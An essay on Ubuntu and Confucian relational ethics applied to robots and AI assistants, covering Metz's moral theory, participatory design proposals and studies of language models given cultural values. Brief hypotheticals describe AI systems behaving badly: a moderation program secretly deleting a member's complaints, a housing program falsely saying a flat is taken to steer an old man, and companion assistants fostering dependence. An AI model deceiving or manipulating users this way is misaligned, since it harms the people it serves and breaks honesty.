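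The 2007 principle is also a maximizing principle, with harmony in place of happiness. It would let a doctor kill one healthy person and give the organs to three others, if the three went on to have more friendly relationships than the one would have had. Metz (2011) uses this case to reject the principle. He replaces promoting friendly relationships with honouring them, which means being as friendly as one can and encouraging friendliness in others without using very unfriendly means. One may treat people in a very unfriendly way only if it is necessary to counter comparable unfriendliness from them. He developed the theory at length in *A Relational Moral Theory* (2022). In *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory*, Metz (2025) writes that the principle now prescribes "respect for our capacity to be party to relationships of identity and solidarity".

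Under the 2007 wording, a program that moderates a residents' online forum might secretly delete one member's honest complaints because everyone else got on better when the complaints were gone. The later version rules this out because the program would be deceiving and silencing someone who has done nothing unfriendly.

### Human dignity

Metz's essay *African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility* appears in Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021). He grants that utilitarianism appeals to programmers because it is impartial and seems easy to quantify, but argues against it using four values widespread in sub-Saharan Africa. His own principle largely supports the same conclusions.

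In his first case, a self-driving car carries two critically injured passengers who will die unless it reaches a hospital soon. It can get there in time only by running down a pedestrian. A car that maximizes utility would do so, because one death is better than two. Metz holds that the pedestrian's dignity, and therefore his right to life, forbids it. African thinkers have traced human dignity to a divine life force or to people's relationships, but the argument works on either view. On Metz's own principle, dignity comes from the capacity for friendly relationships, and killing somebody who has done nothing unfriendly gravely disrespects that capacity.

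A utilitarian could reply that people would be terrified of such cars, and that the fear would outweigh the lives saved. Metz discusses a similar reply about a sheriff who frames an innocent man to stop a mob from killing two others, and he answers by stipulating that nobody ever finds out. That stipulation is fair for a sheriff who acts once, but much less realistic for software that runs in a million cars. Metz also makes the designer the moral agent, so the act to evaluate is choosing a program. A utilitarian designer might well decide that the car should never run anyone down, even to save more lives, and would then agree with the title of Metz's essay for utilitarian reasons.

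However, her agreement would depend on how the public reacted. If people got used to such cars, she would have to reconsider, but Metz would not. He sets aside rule-utilitarianism, which judges general rules by their effects. In a footnote he says many of his objections apply to it too, but that showing this would take extra work. That work seems necessary here, because a program is much like a rule.

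### Group rights

The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives rights to peoples as well as individuals, including a people's right to resist domination. Metz imagines foreign powers enslaving a small African people to mine minerals for the powers' economies. If enough people abroad benefited, an automated weapon that maximized utility could fight for the enslavers. Metz thinks it should help the revolt, however many people benefit from the enslavement. His principle supports this because the enslavers' conduct makes force against them necessary.

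This is a good case against utilitarianism, but it doesn't depend on group rights, because each enslaved person has an individual right not to be enslaved. A better test of group rights would be a system that chooses schoolbook languages for an education ministry. Suppose it finds that children will earn slightly more as adults if it spends the whole budget on the majority language. Every child gets a decent education, but a language with 9,000 speakers dies out. If this wrongs anybody, it seems to wrong a people, and a system that adds up individual welfare could easily leave that wrong out.

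The weapon would also be very hard to specify. It would have to identify the oppressed side, and in many wars both sides claim to be oppressed. In practice, whoever deployed it would decide in advance which side that was, and an occupying army is unlikely to buy a weapon that might attack its own troops.

### Family first

A household robot can save either its owner's mother, who is old and sick, or a young and healthy visitor. Expected utility probably favours the visitor. Metz thinks the robot should save the mother, at least by default, because people owe more to those they are close to. The golden rule gives no answer because both women want to be saved. Metz makes this point in general terms, calling the rule indeterminate when someone must bear a burden or when not everyone can receive a good.

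But the woman is not the robot's mother. The robot has no family or people of its own, so if it is a tool, the partiality has to be its owner's. This works well enough when one person controls the robot and nobody else has a claim on it. It doesn't settle what the robot should do if two sisters-in-law own it and both their mothers are in the house, or if a landlord provides it for twenty flats. The manufacturer can settle such cases only by choosing a default.

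Metz's view also doesn't require a machine to favour its user in everything. The partiality he defends mainly concerns whom to help, and he holds that strangers normally have a right not to be treated in very unfriendly ways, even to benefit someone close. A car therefore may not run down a stranger to get its owner's mother to hospital.

A utilitarian can accept some partiality, because families look after each other efficiently and might not trust a robot that ranked them against their guests. She would still want the robot to save the visitor whenever that did more good overall, including any effect on trust. Molefe (2017) makes a different objection in *Relational Ethics and Partiality*, that a theory that makes relationships morally fundamental cannot account for partiality tied to the agent. If relationships are what matter, it is unclear why the robot should not save whichever woman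 has the closer family. Metz now says that having shared a life with people gives an agent extra reason to help them. That explains the owner's duty to her mother, but it doesn't give the robot the same reason, because the robot hasn't shared a life with anyone.

How much extra weight family should get is also unclear. Metz's critic Edwin Etieyibo compares buying one's son a toy or new shoes with giving a stranger abroad a farming tool needed for subsistence. Metz replies that the choice depends on details such as whether the son's old shoes are worn through, and that a relative's moderate needs can sometimes come before a stranger's urgent ones. A parent may be able to apply this guidance, but a programmer would need something closer to a numerical rule for weighing a relative's needs against a stranger's.

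### Partiality in public services

Metz agrees that officials who put their families first are corrupt. In *African Moral Theory and Public Governance*, he rejects favouritism toward officials' relatives and political parties, but allows the state to sometimes favour veterans and victims of its own injustices. In *Just the beginning for ubuntu* (2014), he adds that a state would not be treating its residents as equals if its clerks favoured the people they got on with. He therefore wants clerks to keep their distance and follow impartial rules. An automated housing office built on this view would rank applicants by need, perhaps with some priority for families the state had once evicted. Most of its decisions would probably resemble a utilitarian's.

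In one of Metz's examples, a doctor has programmed a robot to nurse a long-standing patient in a hospital. Metz thinks it would be wrong to let the robot neglect this patient for another doctor's patient whose needs are slightly greater. This is plausible in a private clinic, but in a public hospital, where both patients have the same claim to care, it looks like the favouritism he condemns in clerks. A full answer would need a theory of just institutions, which he has left to a later book.

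### Self-sacrifice

Utilitarianism can forbid self-sacrifice as well as demand it. If a hungry mother would benefit more from a meal than her hungry son, she has to eat it herself. Metz thinks she is allowed to give it to him. He applies the same idea to a care robot that a parent has set to save a sickly child first in a fire. A robot that maximizes utility would ignore the setting if the parent had more good years ahead. Likewise, a utility-maximizing weapons system would ignore a senior officer's instruction to give his life less weight than those of two other soldiers if the world would be even slightly better off with him alive.

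A utilitarian can include the parent's own wishes in the calculation. Many parents would rather die than outlive a child, so in most real fires the robot would save the child anyway. But the robot could still override the parent's choice if other considerations outweighed it, and it seems that the parent should be free to make the sacrifice. Of the four arguments, this one is the easiest to build into a product, because the designer only has to provide a setting and make the robot obey it. Even that has complications, because a grandmother may put herself last to meet her family's expectations, and an officer's death may endanger everyone who depends on his orders.

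Metz acknowledges that Kantians also accept human dignity and self-sacrifice, so only group rights and the priority of family might distinguish his position from theirs.

### Whether Ubuntu can guide action

In *The end of ubuntu*, Matolino and Kwindingwi (2013) argue that Ubuntu is obsolete. In passages Metz quotes, they say it depends on "undifferentiated, small and tight-knit communities", which industrialization has largely destroyed. They also object to politicians who call for a return to a harmonious precolonial past and leave no room for other ideas of how to be African.

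Metz accepts much of the complaint about politicians, but points out that misuse doesn't refute an ethic, just as Social Darwinism doesn't refute the theory of evolution. He also argues that Ubuntu has always included hospitality to strangers, and that cities could have more of it. In *letsema*, for example, neighbours went from field to field harvesting each other's crops. A government today could similarly coordinate builders, book donors and retired volunteers to set up school libraries. Metz also defends bureaucracies, which offer little togetherness but meet the needs of large populations efficiently.

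Matolino (2015) answered Metz in *A response to Metz's reply on the end of ubuntu*, and Adeate (2022), in *The end of ubuntu*, reports strong reactions to the original article. Metz seems right that Ubuntu can survive the decline of village life, but his defence of bureaucracy makes it harder to say what Ubuntu forbids if the same ethic approves of both a shared harvest and an office that treats people as numbers.

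Ubuntu also faces a separate charge of vagueness. Metz quotes a South African commentator who said that the meaning of Ubuntu in law "depends on what a judge had for breakfast". He answers with his principle, which he applies to a judge passing sentence. A Kantian judge would ask what the offence deserves, and a utilitarian would ask what would deter crime. Metz's judge would look for a sentence likely to reconcile the offender with the victims. A sentencing program built on his principle would therefore need information about whether the victim would accept an apology or compensation, not just a forecast of reoffending. The principle does offer guidance, but not if the victim refuses all contact.

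### What a designer could measure

A designer can measure some parts of the principle. A hospital that uses a program to schedule its nurses could record how often they agree to swap shifts, ask them whether they think of the ward as "we", and check whether those with sick children get the help they need. Testers could also check whether the program gives nurses false information, hides options from them or forces shifts on them, since Metz counts deception, coercion and exploitation as failures to honour relationships.

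Motives are much harder to measure. A log can record that a nurse covered a colleague's shift, but not whether she did it for the colleague's sake. The program has no good will, so only the people who set its goals can supply it. Somebody also has to judge whether the nurses cooperate freely and whether a penalty is proportionate to the conduct it is meant to stop.

Even good measurements would have to be combined. Suppose a designer scores identity (*I*) and solidarity (*S*) from 0 to 1 and gives identity the weight *w*:

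*H = w × I + (1 − w) × S*

Metz ranks identity and solidarity together above solidarity alone, and solidarity alone above identity alone. If a program gives identity a weight of *w* and solidarity a weight of 1 − *w*, this ranking requires only that *w* lie between 0 and 0.5. A council might use such a program to find a flat for an elderly man. A flat near his old neighbours scores 0.9 for identity and 0.5 for solidarity, and one near a better clinic scores 0.4 and 0.8. Either choice can fit Metz's ranking, because the program picks the flat near his neighbours if *w* is above 0.375 and the one near the clinic if *w* is below 0.375.

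Metz recommends only a "decent balance" between sharing a way of life and caring for people, and says he has no algorithm to suggest for environmental trade-offs. Somebody therefore has to decide how much weight each gets. The obvious person to ask is the man who will live in the flat, which is one reason to design such systems together with the people they affect. The program should also reject very unfriendly means before it compares any scores, because otherwise it would just maximize harmony instead of utility. For example, it must not falsely tell him that the flat near his neighbours is taken in order to steer him toward the clinic.

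## Designing robots and AI systems with Ubuntu principles

Metz uses Ubuntu to judge what a machine does, while other writers use it to work out how people should build machines and what place a machine should have in a community. Their proposals range from a philosopher's sketch of an "Ubuntu robot" to a set of steps for software teams.

### A robot that belongs to a group

In *The Ubuntu Robot*, the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh (2022) argues that robots get their meaning from how people use them, as words do in Ludwig Wittgenstein's view of language. For Wittgenstein, giving orders is a "language-game" with its own rules, and it belongs to a larger "form of life", the way people in a given place do things. Similarly, a robot that serves coffee has to follow the local rules for serving coffee, and if it breaks them, people will think it has failed at the task. It might also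 change the rules slightly by introducing a coffee ritual that people come to like.

This is convincing about manners but less helpful about morals, since a robot can fit a way of life perfectly and still help people do wrong. Coeckelbergh denies that every change a robot brings is acceptable, and says that moral philosophers or the community can evaluate these changes. But the standard for that evaluation has to come from somewhere other than Wittgenstein.

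In Coeckelbergh's account, a typical Western social robot keeps a lonely person company and carries out that person's wishes. An Ubuntu robot would be a member of a family or village, with a social role in it. It would learn the community's ways much as a child does and take its goals from the group, perhaps through individuals. It would still help individuals, but as members of a group that needs support. Coeckelbergh doubts that people who find companionship in their community would accept a robot built to relieve loneliness.

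Suppose nine relatives share such a robot and have agreed to use it for the maize harvest. If a grandson tells it to carry his boxes into town during the harvest, it should refuse. This case is easy because the family has already decided, but Coeckelbergh does not explain how the robot would find out what "we" want when the family is divided. In practice, whoever spoke for the family would control the robot.

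Coeckelbergh's paper does not offer a design. He says that an Ubuntu robot might be technically the same as a Western one, because the difference lies mainly in how people use it and what it learns from them. This follows from his theory of meaning, but it gives engineers very little to build. His practical suggestions are an art project, in which a robot would prompt people to reflect on their own way of life, and participatory design, in which people from Ubuntu cultures would ideally have a say in how the makers interpret Ubuntu.

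He also considers the objection that Africa needs clean water more than robots. He answers that high and low technology can go together, and that the West probably needs the Ubuntu robot more than Africa does. This makes the robot mainly a way for the West to examine itself, which is a respectable purpose but different from serving a village.

### From rationality to relationality

Sabelo Mhlambi had made a more political argument two years earlier, in a paper for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. In the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality*, Mhlambi traces the faults of AI to the Western idea that rationality makes someone a person. That idea helped justify denying full standing to women and colonized peoples, and the resulting inequalities shape the data AI learns from. Because AI seems rational, people overlook the fact that it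 is copying discriminatory patterns.

Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, explains the alternative. People become persons by serving their community, and Mhlambi measures this by social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Someone who damages any of these can lose personhood, and others may then say *akumuntu lowo*, "not a person". Personhood can also return. Mhlambi finds several faults in automated systems by this standard:

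- Surveillance destroys privacy, and with it human dignity.
- Predictive policing treats people as data points, separate from their communities.
- Companies extract data much as colonizers extracted resources, and justify it in the name of computing.
- Technology companies employ few people from marginalized communities, and so misunderstand their experience.

These complaints are serious, but not all of them depend on a theory of personhood. A predictive policing program sends officers back to a neighbourhood because its records contain many arrests there, whatever its makers believe about personhood. A Kantian, who bases dignity on rationality, could condemn the program too. The historical point is stronger, though it also counts against Mhlambi's own standard. People who wanted to exclude women claimed that women were less rational, and a government that wants to exclude protesters could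 just as easily claim that they disturb social harmony.

Mhlambi's main remedy is to govern AI by its effects on relationships and communities. In an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), he accepts that a process aiming at fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow". Delaying a new tenant-scoring system does little harm, but delaying a system that detects tuberculosis could lead to deaths. *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (Mhlambi and Tiribelli, 2023) proposes a more specific change, which is to rethink AI ethics' principle of autonomy in relational terms, because the usual version misses harms that come from colonization and fall mostly on people who are already marginalized.

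### Data about more than one person

The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) reports that writers have used Ubuntu to challenge the established model of data consent, in which each person controls their own data and decides whether to share it. But a man who uploads his genetic test also reveals something about his sister, and a lender can use the records of thousands of borrowers to judge someone who never gave consent. Individual consent can't justify these uses, so some writers propose a data commons, in which a community governs its data as a shared resource. The article acknowledges that feminist ethics supports much the same conclusion.

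Ubuntu is less clear about privacy within the group. Mhlambi condemns surveillance for destroying privacy, but *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu* (van Norren, 2020) says that Ubuntu favours openness toward group members over individual privacy. The two positions are compatible if Mhlambi objects only to surveillance by companies and the state. A clinic's program could then hide a woman's HIV result from a drug company but show it to her in-laws, even though she may want to hide it from them most of all. To prevent this, a designer would need to include an individual right to privacy.

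Van Norren also rewrites twelve AI principles from a UNESCO commission in Ubuntu terms. Autonomy belongs to the group as well as the individual, democracy means participation and consensus, and developers owe explanations to the group. The requirement to explain could change a product, since an explanation for a village meeting would differ from a letter to one rejected applicant. Most of the other principles are short phrases that a team could interpret in many ways.

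### Trust as a relationship

*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, January 2026) gives developers the most detailed guidance. It objects to frameworks, such as the European Union's "Trustworthy AI", that treat trust as a property engineers can build into a system and auditors can certify. A hospital's program might pass every audit while patients still had good reason to distrust the people who run it. Amugongo and colleagues argue that trust is a moral relationship among people in which both sides have duties and accept some vulnerability, and that AI only mediates it. They propose four principles.

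| Principle | Where it comes from | What a development team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Communitarianism | African communitarian thought, including Ubuntu | Involve communities in major decisions and make sure marginalized groups benefit |
| Respect for persons | Behrens's alternative to the principle of autonomy in bioethics, with Metz's account of personhood | Seek collective as well as individual consent, and respect people whatever their rational capacity |
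| Integrity | Writing on honesty, consistency and moral conduct, with human rights as a guide | Disclose training data, document quality checks, and take responsibility for failures |
| Design publicity | A proposal by Loi and colleagues for transparent algorithms | Explain from the start what the system is for and why it has the design it has |

Amugongo and colleagues chose these principles because they put the community's well-being first. They did not derive them step by step from a definition of Ubuntu. They took integrity and design publicity largely from other literature and reinterpreted them in relational terms. This borrowing is not a flaw, but it means a team could accept half of the principles without holding any view about Ubuntu. They also selected the principles from scholarship, although they want communities to help set the terms for every later step.

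They think another standalone framework would have little effect, so they amend agile development, a common method in which programmers build software in short cycles and revise it after feedback. Their main example is a program that advises doctors on antibiotics.

1. *Requirements.* Patients, clinicians, pharmacists and developers agree on a goal in workshops, such as fewer inappropriate prescriptions without worse outcomes.
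2. *Data collection.* Clinicians and the community help decide which records to use. Patients can control the reuse of their own records without penalty.
3. *Design and development.* Workshop participants try realistic cases and say whether the program's explanations make sense to them. The team records why it chose each kind of explanation.
4. *Evaluation.* Participants help define success, and the team watches for side effects such as doctors tiring of alerts. Testers also look for ways in which someone could use the advice to coerce a patient.
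5. *Deployment.* A committee representing everyone involved reviews the program regularly, and a dashboard shows doctors how often it fails. The team can restore an earlier version if an update makes the advice worse. When bad advice hurts a patient, the team admits it, investigates and tries to repair the damage.

Much of this is good participatory software development under any name. The rule about data goes further, and can be stated as a schema:

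*A team may use B's data only if B consents and B's community approves.*

This protects B's relatives and neighbours from uses that B alone would have allowed. It also lets the community stop B from contributing. A woman with a rare disease might want researchers to have her records, but a committee that had never met another patient like her could refuse permission.

The steps also give a team no guidance for when the principles conflict. A patient with a sore throat may want antibiotics, but unnecessary prescriptions make the drugs less effective for everyone later. Communitarianism seems to support refusing, while respect for persons gives some weight to the patient's choice. The workshop can't include the future patients whom resistance would harm.

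In a second example, an AI tutor for schools in South Africa and Namibia would support teachers without replacing them. It would work in indigenous languages, avoid shaming pupils for mistakes and encourage them to learn together, partly because apartheid left pupils divided. Amugongo and colleagues argue that replacing teachers would destroy the relationships through which children grow. This is a good reason to keep a teacher, but it is little help to a school that can't find one.

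Amugongo and colleagues did not try these steps in practice. Both of their examples are hypothetical, and they acknowledge that they offer no way to measure trust. Nobody yet knows whether a team that followed the steps would earn more trust than one that ran ordinary user workshops.

### A robot with African manners

There appears to be no published field test of a robot or AI system designed from Ubuntu principles. Akinade, Ranchod and colleagues (2025) describe the closest work, a continuing project to equip Pepper, the humanoid robot from the donation study, to speak and gesture in culturally respectful ways. The team includes researchers at Carnegie Mellon University Africa in Rwanda and the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa. They appeal to local culture but not specifically to Ubuntu.

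Akinade (2023) suggests, for example, that a robot should speak softly but audibly to elders and should not walk between people who are talking. Engineers can implement the second rule almost as written, and it could be tested quickly. These rules resemble Confucian *li* more than they resemble anything in Metz, but they cover only manners. A robot could follow them and still sell an elderly woman a funeral policy she doesn't need.

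### Guidance about people and guidance about machines

Most of the Ubuntu proposals concern who takes part in designing a machine, who can object to it and who shares the benefit. They give much less guidance on what the machine should do.

| Question | Guidance | What a designer still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | Communities help set goals, choose data and define success | Who speaks for a divided community |
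| Who can object? | Communities can question audits, and a committee reviews the system | Whether an objection can stop the system |
| Who benefits? | Communities govern shared data, and marginalized groups gain from the system | How to divide the money |
| How should the machine act? | It serves the group, supports relationships and follows local manners | What to do when one member's interests conflict with the group's |

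Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2023), in *The African Value of Ubuntu*, point out that Congolese cobalt and African data help to power AI while most of the wealth goes elsewhere. They want Africans to be able to decide the terms on which they take part. They also describe people a company could easily miss: some appear in no database, some only partly, and others are fully recorded but too poor to interest anyone. A firm that consulted only its existing customers would leave most of them out.

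Consulting a community's leaders may not reach everybody either. The University of Cape Town article discusses work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who criticize patriarchal interpretations of Ubuntu from an African feminist perspective. They note that mines and electronic waste sites often displace or harm women who farm and care for families. If male elders negotiate with the mining company for the village, the process may look communal while those women have no say. A fair process therefore has to guarantee these women a place, even if the elders object.

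*Beyond the Algorithm* illustrates the machine's own behaviour with a medical case. A program may identify a patient's risk correctly and recommend a well-supported treatment, yet take no account of her family obligations, her religion or her ability to follow the advice. It might tell a woman to attend a clinic every Tuesday when she has nobody to look after her children. This suggests a testable rule that the program should ask what the patient can manage before it recommends a treatment. Many programs don't do this, though a good doctor of any philosophical school would.

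An inclusive design process doesn't guarantee that a robot or AI system will behave well. Participants in a workshop could approve a tutor that reads out every pupil's marks to the class, and a foreign company could build a kind one without consulting anybody. Van Norren's objection to care robots concerns whether to use them at all, so consultation about how they should behave wouldn't answer it. Like Friedman, she worries about lost human relations, and she adds that young people grow morally by caring for their elders.

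### One word for a continent

Several scholars worry that "Ubuntu" has become just a label. Nyamnjoh (2025), of the University of Cape Town's EthicsLab, warns that invoking Ubuntu uncritically risks tokenism, and wants it to help shift power. The University of Cape Town article describes a common pattern in which writers list the problems of AI, introduce Ubuntu as a contrast to Western individualism, and praise care and harmony without showing what would change. This concern differs from the charge that Metz is vague, because even a precise principle could misrepresent the people it supposedly comes from.

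An Oxford keynote, *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics*, adds that treating Ubuntu as Africa's only contribution hides other African thinkers. Many of them start from movement and encounters with strangers, and accept blurred lines between human and non-human. Their work might suit robots at least as well as an ethic of settled community does.

Van Norren flattens the differences among African philosophies when she calls Ubuntu "the root of all African philosophy". She connects Ubuntu with the Nguni languages and Bantu thought, but many Africans speak languages that are not Bantu, including the Akan speakers whose ideas Wiredu and Gyekye discuss. Writers who rely on Ubuntu also disagree about whether an AI system could be a person. Wareham thinks it could in principle, but van Norren says it cannot because it lacks *ntu*, the life force.

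Coeckelbergh anticipates much of this criticism. He admits that a Western philosopher who borrows from Ubuntu may romanticize or appropriate it, and he describes it as an umbrella term for varied practices. He replies that avoiding the risk altogether would end dialogue between cultures, and that general claims are acceptable for his purpose, especially when African scholars have made them. Gwagwa and colleagues defend the word by arguing that sub-Saharan countries share a history of exclusion and broadly communitarian values, and that drawing on an African value would have symbolic and practical benefits. Amugongo and colleagues respond to the related complaint about ambiguity by calling for clear steps guided by experts.

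These replies justify using Ubuntu as a source of ideas, but not assuming that a particular user holds it. Coeckelbergh himself suggests that parts of southern and eastern Africa may already be "post-Ubuntu". A student in Johannesburg, for example, may want a robot that takes orders only from her. The Pepper researchers have a more practical answer to this diversity. They are building their robot's behaviour from adaptable pieces of software, so if people in Kigali and Johannesburg disagree about how loudly it should speak to an elder, the team can change the setting without deciding which city's view is truer to Ubuntu.

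## Role-relative duties for language-model assistants

An assistant built on a language model may need different duties from one message to the next, so changing a setting for each city would not be enough. A student can ask it to check an equation and a minute later ask whether her friends secretly dislike her. If duties come from roles, somebody has to decide which role the assistant is in.

### What people expect from a relationship

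Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, sort people's expectations of a relationship into four functions:

- *Care* means meeting someone's needs without expecting a particular benefit in return.
- *Transaction* means exchanging benefits and keeping track of who owes what.
- *Hierarchy* means coordinating people with unequal authority, to the advantage of both.
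- *Mating* covers sex, romance and having children.

A society can require a function in one kind of relationship and forbid it in another, more or less strongly. In research with Americans, these expectations predicted moral judgments of behaviour better than kinship, closeness or interdependence did. Applied to three kinds of assistant, the scheme comes out roughly like this:

| Role | Care | Transaction | Hierarchy | Mating |
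|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Some, mostly in support of learning | In the background | Sets and corrects work | Forbidden |
| Companion, as a friend | Central | Friends avoid it | Little or none | Usually avoided |
| Shop assistant | Little beyond courtesy | Central | Little or none | Forbidden |

Earp and colleagues built the scheme from the work of psychologists, mainly Daphne Bugental, Margaret Clark and Judson Mills, and took almost nothing from Confucius. They discuss Confucian role ethics in a footnote on cultural differences, where they list the five classical relationships and quote Rosemont and Ames on living one's family roles "to maximum effect". They add that an AI without felt emotion or human connection (*ren*) could disturb social harmony, so a Confucian might advise caution about any relationship with AI. They mention Ubuntu in the same footnote, but only to ask whether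 AI can take part in the relationships that make someone a person. Friedman and Coeckelbergh are among the more than sixty co-authors, but their earlier work on Ubuntu did not shape the four functions.

Earp and colleagues hold that roles help people solve coordination problems, whereas Rosemont and Ames hold that no person exists apart from their roles. Earp and colleagues say their model describes what people expect and does not show that those expectations are right. Their advice to designers rests on ordinary judgments about benefit and harm.

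### A failed exam

Suppose Thandi, who is seventeen, fails a chemistry exam and late that evening asks an assistant to stay with her for a while because she feels awful. Under plain role reversal, every assistant should comfort her, since anyone in her position would want comfort.

A tutor should tell the student that it is sorry and that one exam doesn't settle what she can do. It might ask whether she can talk to someone at home, and offer to go through the paper with her tomorrow. It shouldn't invite her to come back every night to talk about her feelings. A companion can spend longer talking about her disappointment, and shouldn't turn straight to chemistry. It should still encourage her to talk to people who know her, and it shouldn't claim to have been through the same thing.

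Earp and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which a user tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed, don't know what to do anymore and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot changes the subject and recommends looking for help elsewhere. Earp and colleagues think this would be a failure in a mental health screener but might be a sensible boundary in a maths tutor. That seems too lenient on the tutor, because a human maths teacher who heard those words would make sure that the pupil reached somebody who could help. The tutor's role limits how much comfort it should give, but it should still notice danger.

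The tutor's role may also be harder for current models than it looks. *EMNLP* (2025), a study of language models playing teachers, found that the models consistently scored lower on dilemmas requiring nuanced emotional reasoning. Switching on one model's reasoning mode raised its overall score for moral development only from 2.68 to 2.81.

### Where an assistant differs from a person

Several human norms do not carry over to AI companions. Friends look after each other, but Earp and colleagues assume that present AI systems have no welfare, so Thandi does not owe her companion comfort in return. If it acts sad and she spends an hour cheering it up, nobody benefits except perhaps the company that tracks her hours of use.

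An assistant also never gets tired. A friend who sits up with Thandi gives up sleep, which is part of why the gesture means something. The friend eventually has to go to bed, and Thandi then has to ring somebody else or manage alone. A companion has no such limit unless a designer adds one. Earp and colleagues worry that people who get used to endless patience will become less forgiving of human friends.

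It is less clear whether an AI tutor can have authority. If authority requires the capacity for moral responsibility, the tutor can only behave as though it had authority. Pupils may still feel obliged to hand in the homework it sets, and Earp and colleagues leave open whether the pupils would actually be obliged to.

The largest difference is that a company controls the assistant. Earp and colleagues compare this with parents who hire a nanny. The nanny cares for the child within contractual limits, but the parents also care about the child and would prepare the child if the nanny had to leave. A company has no comparable concern for a user and can change the assistant overnight.

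### Obligations that build up over time

The companion's reply may be right on the first evening and wrong on the ninetieth, if Thandi has stopped calling her friends by then. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (March 2026) argues that the usual way of training assistants can't deal with this. In preference training, people compare two replies and developers train the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. The paper objects that this averages away disagreements between cultures, and that it judges replies one at a time while attachment grows over months. In symbols, if *h* is the harm done by one reply and *H* the harm done by a whole relationship of *n* replies, then in general:

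*H(y₁, …, yₙ) ≠ h(y₁) + … + h(yₙ)*

Ninety kind replies can leave Thandi isolated even if each one is harmless. The paper makes the stronger claim that preference training "cannot represent relational ethics at all", because an obligation is not something a user would choose if asked.

The first point is good, but the second is overstated, because preferences can be about long histories and about duties. Developers could ask raters to compare records of two three-month relationships, or ask them what a good tutor owes a pupil instead of which reply they like. This would be slow and expensive, and would raise serious privacy problems. A harder problem is that a user who has become dependent may sincerely prefer the assistant that keeps them dependent, so somebody else has to make part of the judgment.

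The paper's remedy is a framework called Relate, which sorts systems by the relationship their design encourages.

| Tier | Example | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| 0: tool | Search engine | Ordinary product safety |
| 1: instrumental | Adaptive learning platform | Openness about how it adapts to the user |
| 2: affective | Chatbot with lasting memory that responds to moods | Responsibility for attachment, and checks for dependence |
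| 3: deep bond | Companion app | Warning before personality changes, and extra protection for vulnerable users |

Before release, a company would record whether the product has features such as lasting memory, a stable persona, emotional mirroring and rewards for daily use. Afterwards it would watch for signs of dependence, including rising use, less contact with other people and distress when the system is unavailable. Nearly all of these duties protect the user, although the paper is about the moral standing of AI.

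The sample assessment covers Replika, a companion app. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, its maker removed romantic and sexual conversation without warning. The paper cites Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, who found that the share of posts about mental health on a Replika forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65% after the change. This is decent evidence that sudden changes can hurt people, but it doesn't show that Relate would have prevented the harm.

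The paper also scores seven sets of AI rules and principles, including the European Union's AI Act, and gives them an average of 0.08 out of 1 for attention to relationships. Two coders agreed on 91% of their judgments about whether a document addressed a topic at all. But the topics were those Relate was designed to cover, so the low scores are not surprising. The paper does not train or test a model, and it acknowledges that nobody has a validated way to assign the tiers. It draws on feminist and posthumanist theory and makes no link to Ubuntu or Confucian thought. It describes its background as mainly Western and calls for testing elsewhere.

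### Confucian and Ubuntu principles in language models

A few studies have tried to give language models Confucian or Ubuntu values, though none appears to test duties that vary with the assistant's role. In *PICACO*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) changed only the instructions that models received. They defined "Confucianism" as benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, four values from a standard list in psychology. Models answered 800 test prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, marking down those that strayed from the question.

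| Instruction | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| Follow the four values | 3.31 | 3.16 |
| Follow them and reason step by step | 3.03 | 3.13 |
| Instruction refined automatically by PICACO | 3.79 | 3.47 |

Asking these models to follow Confucian values made them slightly less Confucian on this measure. Jiang and colleagues found that some answers only named the values and added generalities. Both models are old, and the plain instruction worked much better with o4-mini, a later reasoning model.

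The definition is a bigger problem than the age of the models. It leaves out *shu*, roles and remonstrance, and a minister who corrected his ruler might well lose marks on conformity. Without any instruction, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 2.66 for "modern liberalism", which included hedonism and stimulation. High scores on the Confucian scale may therefore partly reflect the cautious, kindly tone that assistants already have.

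*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) used the same scale on a driving system guided by Chinese philosophy. It averaged the four values, multiplied the average by the relevance score and divided by 5. The system scored 4.40 out of 5. A careful driver would probably do well on security and conformity without Confucian guidance, so the score is weak evidence that the philosophy improved the driving.

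The most developed Ubuntu system is a therapy chatbot for South Africa. For *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue*, Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues (2026) rewrote a set of therapy dialogues and trained a language model on them. Standard cognitive behavioural therapy might encourage a depressed person to take up exercise or a hobby, while the chatbot encourages social participation, prayer and culturally meaningful practices. Where a therapist would ask what evidence supports a gloomy thought, the chatbot also brings in the family and community. It uses respectful titles such as "Mama" and "Tata", and everyday words such as "tired" in place of "depressed".

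Clinical psychologists supervised the work. Forane and colleagues evaluated the model on case studies written with expert help but have not yet tested it with users. Thandi's case shows why user testing matters. The framework ties self-worth to what a person contributes to family and community. That could comfort her, because she matters to her family whatever her marks. But if she thinks she has wasted her parents' money, a reminder of what she contributes could make her feel worse.

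Simply naming Ubuntu in an instruction is also risky. *Insidious by Design* (2026) argues that language models reflect an individualist reading of Ubuntu when they write African characters whose personhood consists mainly of sacrifice for the family. More generally, *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) reports earlier results, across 16 languages, in which ethical instructions did not uniformly improve a model's behaviour. Other work is still exploratory. For example, *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asks how agents could learn role obligations inspired by *ren*, but doesn't test a method.

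A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could send Thandi's message to the same model acting as a tutor and as a companion. They could instruct it to follow Confucian role duties in half the trials and simply to be kind and sensible in the other half. Teachers and parents could then judge the replies without knowing which instruction had produced them.

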